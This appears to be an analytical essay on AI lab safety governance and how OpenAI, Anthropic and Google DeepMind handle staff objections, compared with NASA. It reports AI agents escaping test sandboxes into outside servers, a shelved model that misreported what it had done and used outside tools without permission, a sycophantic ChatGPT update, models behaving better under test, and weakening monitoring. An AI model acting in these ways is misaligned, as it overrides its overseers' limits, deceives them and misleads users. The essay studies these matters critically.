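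The new framework also comes close to requiring reopening conditions. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. If the reasoning fails for a model covered by EU law, the framework calls for a new risk assessment and an updated report, whereas a reopening condition would stop the work until someone had reviewed it.

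### What OpenAI's board can stop

OpenAI's strongest check on the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the board can reverse his decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured further commitments in the October 2025 restructuring. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and according to Not For Private Gain, it has an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt releases. Directors making these decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' interests.

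The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no pushback. He said its requests for information or data had also caused delays in many other cases. These two formal requests are better evidence that the committee's veto works than any clause in a charter, though the public doesn't know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

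The committee still differs from a technical authority at NASA, who works alongside the project every day. The committee's members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee therefore depends heavily on what the company chooses to report. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board, though the agreements required a second by late October. Two directors appointed since the restructuring run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends.

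### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most of the 2025 framework concerns releases, but a model can also do harm during training, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that no frontier *reinforcement learning* run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.

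Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's guidelines require the safety case to cover how the team keeps training from teaching the model bad behavior and how it contains and monitors the model. For example, the team should find and fix training tasks on which the model can score well by cheating, and keep attacking its own sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs. It should also keep unalterable records of what the agents did.

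#### The dissent report

After the team has written its safety case, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes up both in a *dissent report*. The training team has to respond to it. This improves on the 2025 framework because every run produces at least one written objection and an answer, even if nobody on the staff dares to object unprompted.

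But the author is doing an assigned job, and in the experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, appointed critics were less effective at stimulating good thinking than people who sincerely disagreed. The author may also share a manager with the people whose argument he is criticizing. A lab could reduce both problems by first asking who doubts the plan, inside or outside the team, and assigning the report to one of those people.

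#### Three vetoes

The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about the framework's first version, had similarly proposed that four groups should all have to approve a risky release or continued training, and that each should have a "big red button" for emergencies. It argued that this arrangement would have prevented the Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not block.

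That may be true of a veto held by engineers, but OpenAI gives its vetoes to people of much higher rank. Robert Lund also outranked the engineers at Thiokol, and he agreed with them until his own superior pressed him. The new vetoes help an engineer at OpenAI only if she can convince one of the reviewers and that reviewer then holds out against his colleagues.

Whether a safety lead can maintain an objection depends on whom they report to. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes an executive in charge of both teams. If the safety lead now reports to someone who also has to deliver the research, two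 of the vetoes may no longer be independent. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers with vetoes let through 2.7% of bad plans. If one of them always voted with another, they would let through 9%.

One argument for the merger is that safety staff who sit with researchers hear about problems sooner. NASA's technical authorities also work closely with projects, but don't depend on them for money or appraisals.

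The same reorganization may have weakened the testing behind the decisions. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters because the Safety Advisory Group can judge only the evidence prepared for it.

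#### Automatic pauses and personal responsibility

Under the guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert from the monitoring system by its deadline. As with Google's error budgets, the work can stop without anyone having to take the risk of objecting.

A rule that pauses a run only when nobody responds to an alert is weak, because someone can acknowledge the alert and carry on. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a security evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents later broke into Hugging Face. Such a rule would not have helped, because people had seen the problem and judged it tolerable. For serious alerts, the run should stay paused until someone outside the team agrees it is safe to continue.

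The guidelines have a better rule for new discoveries. If anybody finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run at once. This reopening condition applies even if no problem has appeared in the model's behavior so far.

At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of a training run is personally responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in performance reviews. This gives leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but also to understate incidents. OpenAI could avoid this by penalizing leaders for incidents that others find and crediting them for ones they report themselves.

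During an investigation of a serious incident, staff would also be able to request the raw records of what the model did and samples of its output. An engineer could then check the official explanation herself, which she can't do with a summary. Auditors are also supposed to get enough access to check the safety case.

#### What is in force

The 2025 framework, the 2026 legal framework and the board committee's powers are all in force, though the 2025 framework has been under revision since August. The training guidelines are less settled. In September OpenAI called them "initial" and safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it was still working on a framework to codify them. Bu reports that the company was already applying the recommendations.

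By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of its process. A review is required before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes partly address the stage between training and release, which the older framework covered in little detail. It is still unclear whether the chief executive, who makes all final decisions under the 2025 framework, could overrule a reviewer's veto on a training run.

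OpenAI must also continue its safety-case program without Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers it fired, who had co-led the program, according to Korbak and colleagues. They addressed their letter to three oversight bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

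### Anthropic's officer and its outside reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives more power to one named official. Under the 2025 version, staff reported on a model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and those comments with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. An objection could therefore reach the board without several managers softening it first.

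The officer's approval was part of the decision, so the officer could presumably block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do. But Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic gave the job in 2024, was not independent of the research, because he was a co-founder and the company's chief science officer.

Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to set up a way to take complaints about the officer to board members. As at OpenAI, this route is for reporting broken rules, so it is less useful to an engineer who simply thinks a decision is wrong.

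In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training, regardless of what competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind. It also gave published risk reports a larger role. Someone who objects to a training run can therefore no longer point to a fixed rule that requires the company to stop, but she and outsiders can challenge the argument in the risk reports.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about an early report on misalignment risk, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says that outside reviewers wrote their own fact check and disagreed with some details, but agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the talk, Anthropic had committed to writing such reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

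METR was much more critical in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

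If a model is considered safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that reasoning no longer holds when its successor can. Anthropic should therefore reopen the decision after any large gain in ability, even if no model has misbehaved.

METR's review also shows why access matters, since an outsider who had seen only the published report would have viewed the monitoring too favorably. METR can't stop a release, but its objection is public and detailed, which makes it awkward for Anthropic not to answer.

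### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which a corporate governance body must review and approve. These bodies include, for example, the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews from public launches to some large-scale uses inside the company.

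A council that must approve a plan has more power than one that only gives advice. But an engineer who disagrees with a plan can't tell from the framework which council makes the final decision, or whether its members work for the executives who want the release.

### How the designs compare with a technical authority

The table sets the labs' designs beside NASA's. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind rows use the 2025 versions of their policies.

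| Who reviews | Reporting line | Budget | Power to stop | Written answers to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical authority | Outside the project | Separate | Yes, but the Administrator can overrule | Required for a Formal Dissent |
| OpenAI's advisory group | Appointed by the chief executive | Set by the chief executive | None | Must record its reasons, but owes staff no reply |
| OpenAI's training reviewers | Senior executives | Not specified | Each can veto a run | Team must answer the dissent report |
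| OpenAI's board committee | The nonprofit's board | Owed by the company, with no evident staff | Can halt releases | Not specified |
| Anthropic's officer | An executive | Oversees resources for the policy | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Must address reports of breaches |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Corporate | Not specified | Must approve the plan | Not specified |

No lab has a reviewer who is close to the work, has a protected budget, can stop the work and doesn't report to the people backing it. OpenAI's board committee is the most independent, and OpenAI's training reviewers are the closest to the work. The simplest improvement would be to give the committee its own technical staff and let them attend the training reviews.

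A safety team's budget at an AI lab has to include computing power as well as salaries, because most tests of a large model need a lot of it. Reviewers who have to ask the research department for computing time can lose an argument because their tests are delayed. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, never got the computing power the company had promised it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

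A duty to answer dissent would be much cheaper. A lab could copy NASA's joint memo without giving anyone a new veto.

### How outsiders score the labs

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published policies on 65 criteria taken from older safety-critical industries. One criterion was a "speak-up culture", in which staff can raise concerns without fear. The companies' totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, which means that much of what these industries expect was missing from all twelve policies.

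The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded AI companies in six areas. Anthropic ranked highest overall and first in five areas, including governance, while OpenAI came first in risk assessment. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek received failing grades.

Scores like these depend heavily on what companies publish. OceanGate's safety manual encouraged employees to raise concerns, which would have earned it some points for speak-up culture even while it was firing people who did. Low scores are probably more reliable than high ones, because a company with good rules has a strong incentive to publish them. To measure whether employees speak up, a scorer would need anonymous staff surveys, the number of formal objections, and how often an objection changed a decision.

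### Can a safety case work for AI?

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some people trained in those methods doubt that they will carry over to AI. Long (2026), a PhD student among the safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying the usual methods to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent systems behave.

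The usual method starts by drawing a *system boundary* around the parts the designer is responsible for. The boundary should be big enough to include the real risks, but not so big that the designer must answer for things she can't control. For a bus battery, it might enclose the cells, the cooling and the charger. The boundary is much harder to place for an AI agent. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in separate sandboxes, but they exchanged messages, got into the company's research systems and then into another company's servers. A safety case for the sandbox alone would have missed most of this, but one that covered everything an agent might reach over the internet would be almost impossible to finish.

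The designer also has to state the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually argues only about its intended use. A battery maker can specify a range of temperatures, but the conditions for a general-purpose model are harder to specify because people use it for almost anything, and some try to make it do harm. Unlike a battery, the model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so good test results may not predict its behavior in use.

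OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

An incomplete safety case can still help an objector by showing where evidence is missing, but leaders may treat a long, signed document as proof of safety. When a lab can't support a step in the argument, it should record that, restrict the training run or release to conditions where the step doesn't matter, and name the executive who accepts any remaining gap.

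## What AI labs did when staff or tests raised objections

Most of the public evidence on how AI labs handle objections concerns OpenAI, because the company has described several of its own decisions and its staff have told reporters about others. This evidence begins in 2019, years before any lab had a written safety framework.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few convincing paragraphs before its text turned into gibberish. The company withheld the full version because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recounts that many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. Some suspected a publicity stunt because OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demo.

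OpenAI published a small version of the model at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how people might abuse it. A team at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. By the time OpenAI released the full model, two graduate students had published their own copy of it, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

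In 2025 OpenAI partly sided with the critics, describing its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" in a post on its approach to safety. It attributed the caution to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, which people had to prepare for by practicing on weak systems. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on the release, replied that none of the caution was based on that belief, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

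The lack of misuse can't settle this. Perhaps GPT-2 was harmless all along, or perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare.

The decision is easier to judge by what OpenAI knew in February 2019. If widespread misuse would have done 30 times as much harm as releasing the full model nine months earlier would have done good, waiting made sense at any risk of misuse above about 3% (1/31). Nobody could have ruled out a 3% risk, because nobody had released such a model before. Releasing the model in stages also produced evidence that OpenAI would not have gained by refusing to release it at all.

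Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune that labs learn most from gradual releases when the releases are frequent and each differs only a little from the last. The versions of GPT-2 differed mainly in size. A lab that releases a very different model every few months learns less from the previous one.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, despite complaints, to meet a date that leaders had chosen. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests, worked 20-hour days and could not double-check their results.

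OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. One member of the testing team agreed that the schedule was tight but said that the tests had still met the company's obligations and that OpenAI was rethinking how it ran such tests.

According to the Journal's sources, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded an internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. In its August safety report, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion as barely "medium", a level at which the company's rules allowed release, so the rush probably did little damage.

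It was still a bad way to decide. The staff had raised a feasibility objection by saying they couldn't test the model properly by the launch date. Leaders kept the date, and the staff cut back on testing. The same pattern turned late battery cells into a fire hazard at the hypothetical bus-battery company. A borderline test result also seems unlikely to have stopped the launch when the party was already planned.

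### The update that flattered its users

A year later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this happened and was unusually frank about having overruled an objection.

To improve a model after its initial training, OpenAI scores its answers and trains it to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new score weakened the older one that had limited flattery. OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, and each change looked helpful by itself.

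Before the launch, the update did well on automated tests and in an *A/B test*, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the experienced testers at OpenAI who spend time talking to each new model reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

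OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because its metrics were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend it became clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

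OpenAI treated the A/B test as evidence against the testers' concerns, but it wasn't, because people enjoy flattery. If 5% of updates flatter users too much, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 15% of the good ones, their unease raises the chance of a problem from 5% to about 17%. A good A/B result would usually lower that chance. But if 90% of overly flattering updates pass the A/B test and 80% of good ones do, a pass raises it slightly, from 17% to 19%.

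Waiting would have done little harm. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers to collect the conversations that bothered them most and turned those into a test. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that seriously affected one user in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people. Although OpenAI could withdraw the update within a day of deciding to, that wouldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice over the weekend.

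The testers' "felt slightly off" resembles Roger Boisjoly's "away from goodness" on the night before Challenger's launch. Both objections came from people who knew the product well but could not quantify their concern. After the rollback, OpenAI gave such objections more weight by changing its safety review to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

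### Two pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems during tests that were supposed to contain them. OpenAI stopped part of its work in response, and Anthropic decided it didn't need to.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons for the slowdown: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence, which OpenAI recognized on August 7, that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Right after the break-in, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI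 was using smaller runs to check that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it.

A preset threshold contributed to the August pause, because OpenAI's 2025 framework required strong safeguards for a Critical model even during development. But the first stoppages came right after the incident, before the August 7 finding. Much of the work that followed was on security. Two employees had told executives months earlier that security was too weak, but their warning had changed little. The incident also showed that monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

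One of the new rules requires the safety, security and research teams to stop a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Under this rule, the responders who let the security evaluation continue in June would first have had to show that the suspicious activity was harmless.

Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). METR later agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of those safeguards.

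The threshold slowed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after finding that it might be Critical. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

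On September 20, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This time, an incident alone seems to have prompted the decision. OpenAI says it resumed on October 1 and now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection. The second escape came a month after the first repairs, which suggests that those repairs were incomplete, though a company that watches its models more closely will also catch more escapes.

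### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside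 tools and services when that might be unsafe.

This is the clearest known case of a major lab giving up a nearly finished product because of what its staff found in tests. The decision is also close to what OpenAI had promised after the flattery episode, when it listed deception among the faults that could block a launch. That promise may have influenced the decision, but so may the timing, since it came during a pause and under heavy public criticism of the company.

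Comparing a model with its predecessor helps reveal that something has gone wrong, but it is a poor way to decide what is acceptable, because a model can be slightly more honest than the last one and still too dishonest to release. NASA's engineers made this mistake when they compared new seal damage with old damage instead of with the specification. Jain also applied the more important test and judged that GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI could make this test stricter by publishing the score a model needs.

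OpenAI moved on to other models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. Shelving the earlier model therefore left a gap of only weeks.

### What staff have said in public

In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak and colleagues. Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also signed, and the software developer Simon Willison cites a later total of 1,324 signatures. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

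The petition is not quite a staff objection. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signers did not ask any lab to stop a particular run, and none of them had to give anything up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

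The petition may still help an engineer who objects later. Her leaders have agreed in writing that the industry may need to slow down, so they can't easily dismiss the idea as alarmist. But they can answer that their own lab shouldn't go first.

In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

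Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees. People who talk to reporters are also more likely than their colleagues to be worried. Her report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side. The companies could measure that with an anonymous survey asking each employee to estimate the risk of releasing a specific model.

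Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe, and the summer's escapes support that point because they happened during internal work. Internal use can also be extensive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If a lab's strictest review comes just before release, a model kept for internal use may not go through it.

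### What tipped each decision

| Decision | Warning | Pressure to go ahead | What seems to have tipped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 held back, 2019 | Staff feared misuse | Outside researchers wanted the model | The staff's concern |
| GPT-4o launched, 2024 | Staff wanted more time for tests | Google's conference the next day | The launch date |
| GPT-4o update released, 2025 | Testers felt uneasy | Good ratings from users | The ratings |
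| Training paused, August 2026 | E-mails about security, then test results for Astra | Release schedule and rivals | An incident, then a preset threshold |
| Training paused, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Rivals | An incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 2026 | Researchers' concerns and worse alignment tests | A launch planned for October | Test results |

In these cases, staff concern alone was enough to make OpenAI delay only in 2019, when it had no commercial product and little to lose by waiting. Otherwise, the company went ahead when staff had only their unease or a request for more time, but it gave up a launch in 2026 when they could point to a bad score. The sample is small, comes from a single company, and leaves out objections that leaders accepted quietly and the board committee's two requests for delay.

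An engineer at a lab will probably do better if she turns a worry into a test and gets her leaders to agree on the passing score before anyone has seen the results. Leaders who wait for an incident before deciding to stop are assuming that they can recover from the first serious one. The break-in at Hugging Face was recoverable, but that is little evidence that the next incident will be.

Tests can also miss real problems. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently could not distinguish a model deliberately trained to be misaligned from ordinary models. Staff may also not see the evidence. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior people still make the important decisions on training and release, but fewer and fewer employees have looked at the work closely enough to object to it.

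### The competition argument

Labs usually overrule requests to wait on the grounds that a lab that waits alone will fall behind less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. American labs and policymakers also worry that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down.

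Suppose two labs can each wait for a safety fix or go ahead without it. A lab that goes ahead while its rival waits takes business worth 6 from the rival. Each lab that goes ahead also adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 200, an expected loss of 4. The first lab's results are roughly as follows:

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 0 | −10 |
| Lab goes ahead | +2 | −8 |

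The lab does better by 2 if it goes ahead, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up at −8 when they could have had 0.

But this depends on the numbers. If each launch added a 4% chance of disaster, going ahead would bring in 6 against an expected loss of 8, so the lab should wait even if its rival doesn't. At 3%, the expected loss equals the business at stake, so the lab gains from launching only if the risk is lower than that. A leader who says that competition leaves her no choice is therefore also claiming that her model's risk is below some limit, and her staff can ask what that limit is. From the public's point of view, the limit is too high because the 200 counts only the labs' own losses, as with the battery company's private threshold.

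The argument is stronger when the rival would cause the same harm anyway. If a careless competitor is about to release a model that anybody can use for cyberattacks, a careful lab prevents very little harm by withholding a similar one. GPT-2 is a mild example, since the students published their copy only about six months into OpenAI's delay. But the argument doesn't apply to an agent that escapes from a lab's own training environment, because pausing the training run removes that danger whatever anybody else does.

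A careful lab may also say that it has to stay ahead so that the most capable models are in careful hands. That could be true, but only if the lab stays more careful than its rivals while racing them, so each test it skips to keep its lead weakens its case. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower some of its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Rules like that can pull every lab toward the standards of the least careful one, even if each lab only means to keep up.

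Short pauses also set a lab back less than the argument suggests. If capabilities double roughly every four months, a figure Pistillo and colleagues cite, a lab that loses two weeks ends up about 8% behind where it would have been. OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model within three months, and still released two new flagship models that fall. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without the August pause even more researchers would have left OpenAI, which would also have hurt it competitively.

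Long pauses are harder because a lab is unlikely to accept one alone. Labs expect AI models to help build their successors soon, which could let an early lead keep growing. If they are right, a lab might never make up a six-month delay. Without naming a length, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they have to. A lab can do this alone if it takes weeks, but if it takes a year, the lab will need its rivals to wait too.

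In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordination "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. A week later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

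### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which was that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and pointed out that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

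This puts the burden of proof on the lab that wants to go further. It could also make objections easier for a lab's leaders to accept, because leaders who stop at a shared limit don't have to explain to investors why a rival went on.

OpenAI suggests measuring how close a model is to a limit by its *perplexity*, which describes how well it predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation, and labs would find it hard to cheat if an outside body kept the test text secret. But it measures general ability, and two models with the same score can behave very differently after reinforcement learning. Perplexity might not have revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions, so the limits would need separate tests of how a model behaves.

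Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without checks and penalties, the agreement wouldn't change the labs' incentives. In the example above, a lab that secretly goes ahead while its rival waits gains 2. To remove that temptation, the penalty would have to be more than 4 if inspectors caught violations half the time, and more than 20 if they caught them one time in ten.

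Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit may be closer than it sounds. Korbak and colleagues, who worked on this question at OpenAI before the company dismissed them, write that frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor, and they want labs to stop making changes that make this worse. A lab could adopt the limit now, before its rivals agree, by writing down how much of its ability to monitor a model it would accept losing before it stops a training run.
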